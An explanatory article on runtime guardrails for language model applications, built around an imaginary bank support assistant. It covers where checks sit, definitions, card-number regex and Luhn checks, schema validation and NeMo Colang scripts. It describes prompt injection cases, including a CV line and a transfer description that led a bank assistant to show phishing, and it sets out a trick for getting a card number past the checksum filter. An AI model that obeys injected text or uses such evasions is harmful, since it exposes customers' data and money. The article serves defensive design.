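# LLM guardrails: runtime checks on language model applications, and how they differ from alignment training and prompt design

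## The parts of a language model application

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Most people use one through an application, which is ordinary software built around the model to answer customers' questions, draft letters or write code. LLM guardrails are checks that run on each request while the application is in use. They work separately from the model's text generation and apply a written policy, and they can block, change, reroute or report what passes through them. Some writers also use the term for training and instructions. Developers add guardrails because training a model and giving it instructions in its input make good behaviour likely but not certain.

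The problems a check can catch depend on its position in the application. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong et al., 2024) describes an AI system as a set of connected modules. Some are models, and others are plain software, such as a database or the screen the user types into. In most real applications, the modules form a chain, and each module's output is the next one's input.

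### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a bank adds a support assistant to its mobile app. The assistant answers questions about the bank's products and looks up the customer's own account. The bank forbids it from giving investment advice or revealing full card numbers.

Finn, the online bank bunq's assistant, is a real example that comes close to this. CX Today's *How bunq's Finn Evolved From AI Search to a Multilingual Financial Assistant* describes how Finn replaced the search function in the bank's app in December 2023 and grew into a support service in 38 languages, with human specialists for the harder cases. bunq says Finn's share of all support activity is around 97 per cent. CX Today found that published claims about how much of the work is fully automated range from 70 to more than 82 per cent.

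A customer of the imaginary bank types, "What was the 14 euros that left my account yesterday, and should I move my savings into your equity fund?" The request then goes through the following steps, and the application could run a check at each one.

1. The app sends the message to the bank's server. The model has not run yet, so a check at this point can stop a request before it costs anything or touches anyone's data.
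2. The bank's code searches a document store and fetches the pages on savings accounts and on the fund. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A check can drop pages that are out of date or that customers have no right to see.
3. The code joins everything into one long text, the prompt. It contains the system prompt (the bank's standing instructions), the earlier conversation, the fetched pages and the new message. A check can strip personal data from this text before it leaves for the company that hosts the model.
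4. The model generates its output. If the bank runs the model on its own machines, a check can read the numbers that the model computes internally and halt the generation partway.
5. Explaining the charge takes transaction data, which the prompt does not yet contain. The model's output at this stage is therefore a tool call, a structured request that names a function and an account. The bank's code carries it out, and a check can first compare the account in the request with the one the customer logged in to.
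6. The database returns the records, and the code adds them to the prompt and runs the model again. Transaction records contain words that strangers wrote, such as the description on an incoming transfer. A check can search them for anything that resembles an instruction.
7. The model produces a draft answer. A check can examine the whole text, or successive pieces of it if the app displays answers as they form.
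8. The answer arrives. Here a customer reads it. In other applications the receiver is a program that extracts a date or an amount, or an employee who decides whether to send the text on, and either can reject it.

An application with many tools may repeat steps 4 to 6 dozens of times before it answers. A model that works in such a loop is called an agent.

The simplest arrangement puts a check at each end of the application. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presents an Nvidia toolkit whose runtime acts as a proxy between the user and the model. In its moderation pipeline, the user's message passes an input check before the model writes a reply, and the reply passes an output check before the user sees it. For the bank, these checks would cover steps 1 and 7. A hostile transfer description enters at step 6, so the input check would never examine it.

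### Weights, tokens and sampling

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the application runs. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole answer of n tokens is then, as Chen and colleagues set it out, a product of these single steps:

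P(y₁ … yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Sampling is the step that picks the next token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as a weighted random choice controlled by a setting called temperature. The model gives each candidate token i a score sᵢ, and at temperature T the token's probability is exp(sᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates. For example, the only candidates after "Your card is" might be "active", with a score of 2, and "blocked", with a score of 1. The software would then pick "active" 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the highest-scoring token approaches 100 per cent.

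This is the main reason the same input can give different outputs. One different token also changes the probabilities for all later tokens, so two answers that first differ at the fifth word may have little in common by the fiftieth.

Output often varies even when the temperature is set to zero. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can alter that order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Willison, 2025) relays a finding by the company Thinking Machines that the output of hosted models varies mainly because server load, and with it batch size, keeps changing. The company's engineers rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected their results, and got an 8-billion-parameter model to run deterministically.

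In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's output varies when it processes a question in a batch with others. They gave exam questions to four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, on Nvidia and Huawei chips, with between one and fifteen other questions in the same batch, and compared the token probabilities across runs as well as the finished text. Tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly and tokens close to 0 or 1 varied much less, so the output is least stable where no token is clearly the most likely. Fu and colleagues ran each model on a single chip, which they regard as the best case, and think variation is likely to be greater when a model runs across several.

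*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that outputs can also change because of new hardware, new library versions, or providers replacing a model without notice under the same name. It also cites experiments in which accuracy on one test suite varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

All this limits what the bank can prove with a trial. An employee who asks the assistant for stock tips and gets a polite refusal has seen only one of its possible responses. If the refusal fails once in a thousand tries and 20,000 customers a day ask something similar, about 20 of them will get a stock tip each day. If the assistant always gave the same response to the same prompt, the bank's tests would be easier to interpret, but they still wouldn't show how it responds to wordings that nobody has tried.

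### What training, the system prompt and code each contribute

A developer first pre-trains a model by adjusting its weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Alignment training then changes the weights further so that the model tends to behave as intended. Chen and colleagues describe the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a smaller set of annotated examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's preferences between outputs to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. An algorithm then adjusts the first model's weights towards answers that score well. Some developers use an AI system to supply some or all of the feedback.

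Alignment training affects every request in every application because it changes the model's output probabilities. For example, it makes a refusal the likely continuation of a request for bomb-making instructions. But the bank normally buys a model that another company has already trained, and that training didn't cover the bank's rule about card numbers.

The bank can state that rule in the system prompt. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (Ayyamperumal and Ge, 2024) lists what developers include there, such as a role, a tone, background facts, an output format, and rules of conduct. Editing the system prompt changes only the text that conditions the next token, not the model's weights, so the bank can revise its instructions in a minute.

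These instructions work largely because model developers train their models to prioritize them. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's scheme for deciding which instructions apply, called the Chain of Command. Under this scheme, OpenAI (2025) wants its models to obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe alternative. This obedience is a trained tendency, and no separate mechanism in the software enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, regardless of who wrote the preceding text.

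The surrounding code behaves like conventional software. It determines which documents and records enter the prompt, which tools are available and what happens to the output. Training makes the model somewhat less likely to print a full card number, and a line in the system prompt makes it less likely still. If the code deletes all but the last four digits before the record enters the prompt, the model cannot copy the full number from that record, however the customer asks. The bank cannot delete investment advice from the input in the same way, because the model composes it afresh. Since the advice can take any wording, a person or a program has to judge the text.

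### What can go wrong

The failures that developers want to catch fall into seven kinds, which become visible at different places on the request path.

| Kind of failure | Example at the bank | Where a check could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Directions for laundering money | Customer's message, draft answer |
| Leaked data | A full card number, or another customer's balance | Retrieved pages, tool results, draft answer |
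| Off-topic answer | A recommendation to buy the equity fund | Customer's message, draft answer |
| Unsupported claim | An interest rate that no product page contains | Draft answer, set against the retrieved pages |
| Malformed output | A sentence where the app needs an amount | Tool call, draft answer, receiving program |
| Smuggled instructions | A command in a transfer's description field | Retrieved pages, tool results |
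| Unauthorised action | A refund outside the bank's rules | Tool call |

Investment advice is off-topic here because of who runs the assistant. The same paragraph would be acceptable in an application for licensed advisers, so the bank can't rely on a general definition of harm to exclude it and has to write the policy itself. Unsupported claims, often called hallucinations, are a problem in almost every application. Chen and colleagues cite the news site CNET, which published personal finance articles from a generative AI system and then found factual errors in more than half of them.

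Smuggled instructions are the only entry in the table that is a cause of failure. In this attack, usually called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will process, and the model treats them as if they came from its user or developer. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve him for interview. Blue41's *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant* reports a test in which text in the description of a two-cent transfer led a real bank assistant to show the customer a phishing message.

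A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input written to make a model or its safeguards permit what they should refuse. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as distinct techniques that can assist each other. IBM's usage is more useful for deciding where to place checks, because a jailbreak usually arrives in the customer's message and an injection in a document or record. Either can lead to a leaked card number, as can an innocent question. A check on the draft answer can catch the number in all three cases without identifying the cause.

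Security specialists classify the risks somewhat differently. The 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, draws on thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which covers much of what the table calls unauthorised action. Misinformation and improper output handling rank lower. Two other entries, supply chain risks and data and model poisoning, concern damage that can occur long before a customer types a question, so a check on live requests can address only the consequences. Harmful content and off-topic answers have no entries of their own, presumably because the list is about security and an assistant can recommend the wrong fund without being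 hacked.

### Two older practices

Runtime checks draw on two practices that predate large language models. One is content moderation, in which websites use software and human reviewers to check users' posts against a written policy and remove or escalate those that break it. The other is the dialogue manager of earlier chatbots. Rebedea and colleagues describe a design in which one component assigned the user's message to an intent, such as reporting a lost card, and a second chose the next step and a reply from a fixed set that a designer had written. A banking dataset they use in their tests has 77 such intents. These chatbots were rigid and took a lot of work to maintain, but a bank could review every possible reply before customers saw it.

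## What counts as a guardrail

Most writers on language models count a program as a guardrail if it reads a draft answer and can block it. Some also count the refusals a model learned in training, and others count the instructions in its system prompt. If a bank asks suppliers whether their assistants have guardrails, a supplier that runs a filter, one that has written a paragraph of instructions, and one that relies on the model's training alone could all answer "yes". Politicians use the word more loosely, for laws and regulations that bind AI companies.

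### Where writers draw the line

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, give one of the narrowest definitions. They work at Enkrypt AI, which has a guardrail product of its own, and they describe a guardrail as a function that takes the model's output and returns what the user will see:

y′ = G(M(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, M is the model, y is its output for x, G is the guardrail and y′ is the final text. A policy function assigns 1 to acceptable text and 0 to text that the guardrail must suppress. In all three designs that Kumar and colleagues test, G returns either y or nothing. Because G is separate from M, the researchers can run several guardrails on the same output and compare the results.

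The formula does not include checks on the input. Under this definition, a filter that rejected a question about making explosives before the model ran would not be a guardrail. Yet Guardrails AI, one of the products tested, can check inputs as well as outputs.

Chen and colleagues define a guardrail system as a pipeline with an input module before the protected model and an output module after it. The input module usually rejects a suspicious request. The output module can also repair a draft, for example by having a second model rewrite an unsafe answer. Chen and colleagues class safety training, defensive prompting and safer decoding as measures that act on the model, and guardrails as a measure that acts on the system around it. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) describes much the same arrangement, with one safeguard on the module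 that receives prompts and another on the module that returns answers.

Other writers also include controls that act between those two points. *SoK* (2025), a review of guardrails against jailbreaks, has a category for checks that analyse the model's internal features while it processes a request. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, counts Guidance AI among its content safety filters. Guidance AI is a tool that restricts which text a model can generate.

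A wider definition counts every control outside the model's weights as a guardrail. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues (2025) write in *Foundation Models as Guardrails* that alignment adjusts a model's parameters during training, while guardrails operate when the model is in use and developers can replace them without retraining it. They count methods that prompt the model to check its own reasoning as it writes as guardrails. Pozo Ramos's glossary entry *guardrails* on Real Python, a site for programmers (updated August 2026), describes controls "applied around a model rather than baked into it" and includes prompt hardening, which means reworking instructions to resist manipulation. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) also lists prompt templates as a way to build guardrails, along with rules that software uses to check the output.

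These writers treat a prompt as external because it doesn't change the weights. Chen and colleagues group it with the model because it influences what the model generates. Both descriptions are accurate, so the disagreement is about whether to draw the boundary around the weights or the whole process of generation.

*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's input, output or both and determines whether and how to take enforcement action. A line in a system prompt doesn't fit this definition because it makes no such determination. But when Dong and colleagues sort protective techniques, they group prompt engineering with output filters, separately from changes to the model's weights.

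Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024) write in *Large Language Model Safety* that guardrails usually work by setting system prompts, such as an instruction to help users in a caring, respectful and honest manner. They categorize classifiers as "monitoring", including Llama Guard, a model from Meta that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues list Llama Guard as a guardrail. Both surveys advise using guardrails, so a reader could install a classifier after reading Chen and colleagues but edit a system prompt after reading Shi and colleagues. The label "monitoring" is also misleading, since Shi and colleagues apply it to a classifier that can prevent Anthropic's Claude 3 from answering.

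The broadest use of "guardrail" goes back at least to the NeMo Guardrails paper. Rebedea and colleagues distinguish embedded rails, which training puts into a model, from programmable rails, which developers add at runtime. Programmable rails don't depend on the underlying model, and people can read their rules. The paper describes prompting as the most common way to add programmable rails. Prompt tuning is a form of training, despite its name, and adds embedded rails for a single application.

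This broad usage is still current. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) survey "guardrail approaches" that include alignment training, prompting, restrictions on decoding, and moderation of finished text. But they argue that builders need something narrower, a runtime mechanism outside the base model that enforces explicit constraints.

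Developer documentation also tends to use a narrower definition. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* defines guardrails as automatic checks on input, output or tool behaviour, and does not mention training or system prompts in the definition.

### Four conditions

A guardrail can be defined as a check that runs on each request while the application is in use, is separate from the generation it checks, applies a stated policy, and reaches a verdict that affects what the application does. This definition distinguishes guardrails from training and prompt design so that the three can be compared.

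A guardrail runs on each request, so tests before launch don't count. Garak, for example, is a scanner that tries thousands of prompts on a model to find known weaknesses. It might reveal that the bank's assistant can leak card numbers, but it doesn't check customers' requests as they come in. Shi and colleagues nonetheless list it in the same category as Llama Guard. "Request" here must include each tool call and each tool result.

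Ramnauth and colleagues object to checks that treat every message in isolation. In education or care, harm often builds up over a conversation in which each reply is acceptable by itself. For example, a tutoring assistant may begin with well-judged explanations and drift towards ones that are too advanced for the pupil. But a check that runs on each request can still read the whole conversation. In Ramnauth and colleagues' system, a second model evaluates each candidate response against rules about how the interaction should develop, and can filter it, redirect it or have the base model try again.

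In practice, a check counts as separate from the model if, for any request it passes unchanged, the model is as likely to generate any given text as it would be without the check. An output filter meets this test, but a line in the system prompt does not, because deleting the line can change the probabilities of every answer, even answers unrelated to it. A separate check can still share weaknesses with the model it protects, for example because both learned from similar data.

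The stated policy makes it possible to tell whether a verdict was wrong. Suppose an application generates five answers and displays the one that scores highest for general quality. This check affects what the user sees, but there is no rule for an answer to break, so there are no false positives or false negatives to count. Dong and colleagues think the hard part of building guardrails is often settling the requirements. The law differs between countries, and an assistant for a company's own staff may need looser privacy rules than a public one.

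The policy is also distinct from what the check measures. Chen and colleagues describe filters that reject prompts with high perplexity, meaning text that is improbable according to a language model. The filters do this because jailbreaks often contain strange strings of characters. The policy here is "no jailbreaks", and high perplexity is only a sign that a prompt may be a jailbreak. A customer who pastes in a garbled error message has not broken the policy, even if the filter rejects the message.

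### The application as a formula

An application with guardrails at both ends can be written as one expression:

answer = output check(model(prompt, input check(x)))

The innermost part, x, is the customer's message, though it can also be a fetched page or a tool result. The input check returns x unchanged, returns an edited version (for example, with an account number masked), or stops the request. If it stops the request, the application sends a prepared reply without running the model.

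"Prompt" means everything else that the application's code gives the model, mainly the system prompt. "Model" includes both the weights and the sampling. The output check passes, changes or blocks the draft, which may be an answer or a tool call. It often needs more than the draft, such as the fetched pages. Llama Guard, for example, can take the customer's message as input along with the answer.

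In the expression, alignment training changes the model, prompt design changes the prompt, and guardrails add the two functions around the model. If both functions pass everything through unchanged, the expression reduces to model(prompt, x), the same application without guardrails.

For an agent, the program re-evaluates the expression at each step, with the latest tool result as x. The expression doesn't represent what happens inside the model during generation, so restricted decoding and checks on internal activations are hard to classify.

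### Monitoring and constraining

Some guardrails monitor, which means they record a violation or alert someone to it. Others constrain the application by blocking the text, changing it or sending the request elsewhere. The bank could use the same classifier for investment advice to email the compliance department after a bad answer has gone out, or to replace the answer before the customer sees it.

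Whether a check is a guardrail or a monitor usually depends on the surrounding code. OpenAI's documentation for its guardrails library describes a "tripwire" that raises an error and blocks execution when a check detects a violation. Blocking is the default, but a developer can suppress the error and handle the violation differently. If the developer's code only logs the violation, the check is a monitor, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

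An alert usually comes too late for the customer in the conversation, although it can protect later ones. The measures around GPT-4 that Shi and colleagues describe affect the account as well as the message. Classifiers identify content that may break OpenAI's usage policies, which can lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban. Monitoring is also an easy way to test a new check. The bank can run the check silently for a month and count how many harmless answers it would have blocked.

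Some tools classed as guardrails only measure an application. Nguyen and colleagues describe TruLens as a framework that inserts measuring functions at chosen points in an application and displays the scores, so that developers can improve the application later. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) defines guardrails as programmable, rule-based systems between users and models, and describes them as blocking unsafe content or issuing a warning, yet it includes TruLens in its comparison of guardrails. Llama Guard, in the same comparison, also fits the definition poorly because it is a trained model and not a set of rules.

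### Borderline cases

Seven cases test the conditions. The right-hand column names writers whose usage includes the case or something close to it.

| Case | A guardrail under the four conditions? | Condition that decides | Included by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal learned in training | No | Separation | Rebedea and colleagues, Ramnauth and colleagues |
| A system prompt that says "refuse" | No | Separation | Rebedea and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, Pozo Ramos |
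| The same model reviewing its own answer | Yes, if the review is a separate call | Separation | Rebedea and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues |
| A decoder that can emit only valid JSON | No | Separation | *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, Ramnauth and colleagues |
| A probe on the model's activations | Yes, if something acts on its score | Effect | *SoK* |
| A monitor that only logs | Yes, if someone acts on the log | Effect | *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, Pozo Ramos |
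| A sandbox | Only where it judges each attempt | Each request | Pozo Ramos |

A trained refusal operates on every request, may follow a written policy and has an effect. The only criterion it fails is separation from the model. The model itself produces the refusal, so when the training doesn't work, the forbidden text appears and no further step checks it against a rule. A system prompt has the same weakness because, as Ramnauth and colleagues put it, prompt engineering does not actively intervene during generation.

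Excluding system prompts complicates the definition, because many guardrails contain prompts of their own. Kumar and colleagues test one design in which a second language model receives a moderation instruction and the draft answer, and returns "accept" or "reject". NeMo's moderation rails work similarly. An instruction is part of the guardrail if it tells a judge how to assess a text, and part of prompt design if it tells the assistant how to write one. Shi and colleagues cite the NeMo paper for their definition, which may be why they associate guardrails with system prompts.

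Self-review has two versions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model that annotates its reasoning and checks that it complies with the rules before it finalises a response, all within one context window. That review is part of the generation, and removing it would change the answer. The other version satisfies the condition because the application's code sends the finished answer back to the model in a new call and acts on the reply.

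Rebedea and colleagues have some evidence that such a second check helps. Their hallucination rail samples several answers to the same question and uses the model to judge whether they agree, since invented facts tend to vary between attempts. They tested it on 20 questions with false premises, which have no right answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 failed to deflect such questions unaided, and the rail intercepted 70 per cent of them. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the rail raised the share of questions deflected or marked as uncertain from 65 to 95 per cent. The sample is very small, and the method misses false answers that the model repeats every time.

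The JSON decoder is the most awkward exclusion. JSON is a standard format for structured data, and the decoder removes every token that would break the format before the software picks the next token. This changes the probabilities the answer is drawn from, and there is never an invalid draft to check. A program that lets the model write freely, tests the result and asks for another attempt is a guardrail, even though it gives weaker assurance that the format is valid. Ramnauth and colleagues note that decoding libraries of this type can guarantee valid syntax, which few of the other measures in their survey can match. The guarantee covers only syntax, so a correctly formatted payment record can still contain the wrong amount. A developer who needs only the format should probably choose the decoder.

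Probes are small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations. They count as guardrails because the model would generate the same text without them. Kumar and colleagues' formula and Chen and colleagues' two modules both leave probes out. A definition that includes them has to cover checks inside the model as well as checks before and after it.

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program runs. If it has no network connection, it does not evaluate requests for network access, because access is impossible. Chen and colleagues therefore treat confinement as a separate subject, the control of an AI system's capabilities. If the sandbox instead checks each attempted connection against a list of permitted addresses, that check is a guardrail, because it applies a stated policy case by case. Under the strict reading, cutting the connection altogether therefore removes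 a guardrail, even though it is safer.

A person can also meet the four conditions. An employee who approves or rejects every refund above a certain sum under a written rule is separate from the model and affects the outcome. Pozo Ramos includes human approval among guardrails in AI coding tools, while OpenAI's documentation lists human review as a different control. OpenAI's distinction is useful because an employee costs more per decision, takes longer and can get tired, so "guardrail" on its own is best kept for software.

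### The case for each usage

The best argument for the broad usage is that users care about the result, not its source. A customer who loses money on a recommended fund is no better off for learning that the filter worked and the training failed. Rebedea and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo on prompts written to provoke harmful answers, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests. The model blocked 93 per cent of the harmful prompts by itself and close to 99 per cent with NeMo's input and output moderation, which also blocked 2 per cent of the harmless requests. Training therefore accounted for most of the blocking. If "guardrail" covers only the moderation that added the last six points, a reader may overestimate the filter and underestimate how much the choice of model matters. Dong and colleagues add that there may be no clear division of responsibility between a model and its guardrails,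 particularly for robustness, and that the two have to serve joint objectives.

The narrow usage is more helpful when something goes wrong, because measures in different places fail in different ways and are controlled by different people. A model trained to refuse a request may comply when the wording is unfamiliar, and only someone with access to the weights can retrain it. The bank's own developers control the system prompt, and a classifier may come from a third company. According to Ramnauth and colleagues, a classifier's coverage depends on a fixed list of categories and a finite set of labelled examples, so it can miss a subtle harm or one in another language. An engineer who reads only that "the guardrails failed" does not know whether to contact the model's developer, edit the system prompt or buy a different classifier.

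The figures from Rebedea and colleagues also support separating runtime checks from trained refusals. They could calculate what moderation added only because they could run the model with and without it. Nobody can switch off a finished model's trained refusals in the same way. Using one term for both makes this comparison harder to describe, and a developer needs the comparison before adding another check.

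The narrow usage can also encourage complacency, if a company treats having a filter as proof that the whole application is safe. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on their toolkit alone, especially for safety, and recommend combining programmable rails with embedded ones. The bank would learn more by asking its suppliers how often the complete assistant gives investment advice, and then which part is supposed to prevent it.

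## Rules, format checks and scripted conversations

Developers can write the rules for many guardrails by hand, without training a model. The most predictable rules match patterns of characters, so the same text always gets the same verdict. The least predictable are instructions in ordinary language, such as "block abusive messages", which a language model has to interpret. Both kinds can appear in the same configuration file, so developers need to check what produces each verdict.

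### Finding a card number

The bank's rule against full card numbers is simple to turn into code. The check first searches the draft answer with a regular expression, which is a compact notation for patterns in text. This one matches 16 digits, with or without a space or hyphen between them:

`\b\d(?:[ -]?\d){15}\b`

Here `\d` stands for any digit, `[ -]?` for an optional space or hyphen, and `{15}` for fifteen repetitions of the group before it. The `\b` at each end prevents a match inside a longer unbroken number.

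Plenty of other things have 16 digits, such as parcel numbers and payment references, so the check runs a second test on each match. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other 15. As the University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm* explains, its purpose is to catch the slips people make when they copy a number, usually one wrong digit or two neighbouring digits swapped. The test, known as the Luhn algorithm, has three steps:

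1. Starting from the right, leave the last digit as it is and double every second digit.
2. Wherever doubling gives more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

Payment companies use 4111 1111 1111 1111 as a test number. In a 16-digit number, the digits to double are the first, third, fifth and so on. The opening pair, 4 and 1, becomes 8 and 1, which add up to 9. Each of the other seven pairs becomes 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The total is

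9 + 7 × 3 = 30

and the number passes. With a 2 as its last digit, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

For any first 15 digits, exactly one last digit brings the total to a multiple of 10, so the checksum discards nine in ten random matches. If the assistant's answers contained 5,000 16-digit payment references a day, the pattern alone would flag all of them, while adding the checksum would reduce that to about 500. The bank could reduce it further by ignoring numbers whose first digits no card network uses.

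The check misses any card number that doesn't fit the pattern, such as one written in words ("four one one one" and so on), one with full stops between the groups, or an American Express number, which has 15 digits. The bank can extend the pattern to 15 digits, but every IMEI number, which identifies a mobile phone, would then match too, because it also has 15 digits and a Luhn check digit.

The checksum creates another gap. A thief with a customer's phone could ask the assistant to print the card number with the last digit raised by one. The altered number fails the Luhn test, so the check lets it through, and the thief can subtract one to recover the real number.

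Patterns that match words are cruder. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide to the software company's AI platform, includes a pattern that blocks any message containing "password", "secret", "token" or "api_key". It blocks the sentence "Here is my password for the system", which doesn't reveal a password. At the bank it would also block "I forgot my password", which is probably one of the most common reasons for contacting support. A message that contained an actual password but none of the listed words would pass.

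These mistakes are at least easy to find and reproduce. The result depends only on the text, so the bank can test each case and rely on getting the same result in use. The same is true of other rules written in ordinary code. One example in Red Hat's guide counts the words in the user's message. It stops the request if there are more than 100 words and only adds a remark about the length if there are between 80 and 100.

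### Checking the format of an answer

Some answers go to a program instead of a person. Suppose the bank uses a model to turn customers' letters about disputed payments into database records. A schema defines the required format of a record, which here must include a numeric amount, a currency from a list of three-letter codes, and a date in year-month-day form. An ordinary program called a validator then checks each answer against the schema.

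The model might first give the amount as "14 euros" and the date as "last Tuesday". The validator rejects both fields and produces an error message for each. The application adds the rejected answer and the error messages to the prompt, runs the model again and validates the new answer. Developers normally limit the number of attempts. If the last one fails, the application gives up or passes the letter to an employee.

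If each attempt were valid with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts would fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 95 per cent, three attempts would all fail for one letter in 8,000. Real attempts aren't independent. The error message should make a second attempt more likely to succeed, but some letters will fail every time, for example because the customer never mentions a date. Retrying can then do harm, because a model given the error "date is missing" may well invent one. The schema should allow an empty value wherever the letter might lack the information.

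Constrained decoding, the method behind the JSON decoder, prevents format errors instead of detecting them. The developer supplies the schema, or a grammar describing the permitted text, before generation starts. At every step, the decoder sets the probability of the invalid tokens to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token i in A is

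P′(i) = P(i) / Σ P(j), summed over every j in A

Suppose, for example, that the model has just written the field name "amount", and the candidates for the next token are a quotation mark (60 per cent), the number 14 (30 per cent) and the number 1400 (10 per cent). The quotation mark would begin text such as "14 euros", so the decoder removes it. The probability of 14 rises to 75 per cent and that of 1400 to 25 per cent. The record is now certain to contain a number, but there is a one in four chance that it is the wrong one.

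Although constrained decoding isn't a guardrail under the four conditions, developers often have to choose between it and validation. It saves the cost and delay of retries. However, it requires control over the choice of tokens, so the bank has to run the model itself or find a provider that offers the feature. An answer can still be invalid if it reaches the length limit before the closing bracket. If the most likely continuation is "the letter gives no date", a decoder that permits only dates will force the model to produce a date anyway.

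Validation can enforce rules that are hard to put into a grammar, such as requiring that the account exists or that the payment date is not in the future. It also works with any model, because it needs only the finished text. A developer can constrain the format during generation and then check these rules afterwards.

Neither method ensures that the content is true, so a record can satisfy the schema and still give 1400 euros instead of 14. To detect the mistake, a program has to compare the record with something else. If the payment is in the bank's transaction log, a few lines of code can look up the amount. If the only evidence is the wording of the letter, a person or a model has to read it, and the result is less certain than that of a format check.

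### Scripted conversations

A developer may also want rules for the course of a conversation, for example that the assistant always declines to recommend investments. NeMo Guardrails has a scripting language for such rules, called Colang. A Colang script consists of flows, which are short sequences of steps. The bank's flow might have only two steps: the user asks for investment advice, and the assistant explains that it can't give any. Each step is a label, called a canonical form, for the meaning of a message. The developer attaches a few example sentences to the labels for users' messages.

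Rebedea and colleagues describe three stages that follow each message:

1. **Name the user's intent.** The software searches the developer's example sentences for those most similar to the new message and puts them into a prompt. The language model then writes a label for the message.
2. **Choose the next step.** If a flow matches the label, the software follows the flow. If none does, the language model proposes a step.
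3. **Generate the message.** If the developer has written a reply for this step, the software sends it word for word. Otherwise the language model composes one.

Earlier chatbots could choose only from a fixed list of intents, but here the model can write a label that the developer never listed, so a short script can cover related requests. In Rebedea and colleagues' example, a travel assistant has a flow for booking bus tickets, and the model should generate a similar one when a user wants a flight.

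The amount of scripting varies by message. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* follows an example assistant whose only flow is a greeting. "Hello!" takes one call to the language model, to name the intent, and the flow and prepared replies handle the other two stages. "What is the capital of France?" matches no flow, so the model handles all three stages. This takes three calls and 1.79 seconds, compared with 0.48 seconds for the greeting. The assistant answers the question even though its script doesn't mention geography. A flow restricts only the subject it covers, so the bank's flow on investment advice would not stop the assistant from giving legal advice.

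Once a message has the right label, ordinary software produces the bank's refusal every time. But a language model writes the label, and Rebedea and colleagues tested how often it was right by converting a set of banking questions with 77 intents into a Colang script and running it on 231 messages, three for each intent. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the exact label for 77 per cent of the messages, and gpt-3.5-turbo for 38 per cent. Many of gpt-3.5-turbo's labels differed from the script only in wording, and its score rose to 73 per cent when the software also accepted labels that were close in meaning.

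The number of examples the developer wrote made a large difference. With only one example sentence for each intent, text-davinci-003 got 50 per cent of the labels exactly right instead of 77. If a bank writes only one example sentence about investments, its rule will therefore be weaker than it looks in the script.

In the 2023 version, the three stages also made an answer cost about three times as much as an ordinary one and take about three times as long, because each call could start only after the previous one finished. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes two shortcuts. One has the model predict the label, the next step and the reply in a single call. The other skips the model in the first stage and uses the label of the most similar example sentence. This makes labelling more repeatable, but a message in unusual words can still get the wrong label.

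### Checks that ask a language model

The toolkit's checks for facts, hallucinations and harmful content each rely on a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question, although they look even more like fixed rules because a developer can switch them on with a few lines of configuration.

The fact-checking question is whether the retrieved documents support the draft answer. Rebedea and colleagues tested this check on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of questions, source passages and answers. They had text-davinci-003 rewrite correct answers into similar-looking ones that the passage did not support, then mixed the two kinds in equal numbers. Both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo gave the right verdict about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. gpt-3.5-turbo was better at spotting unsupported answers, and text-davinci-003 was better at accepting supported ones.

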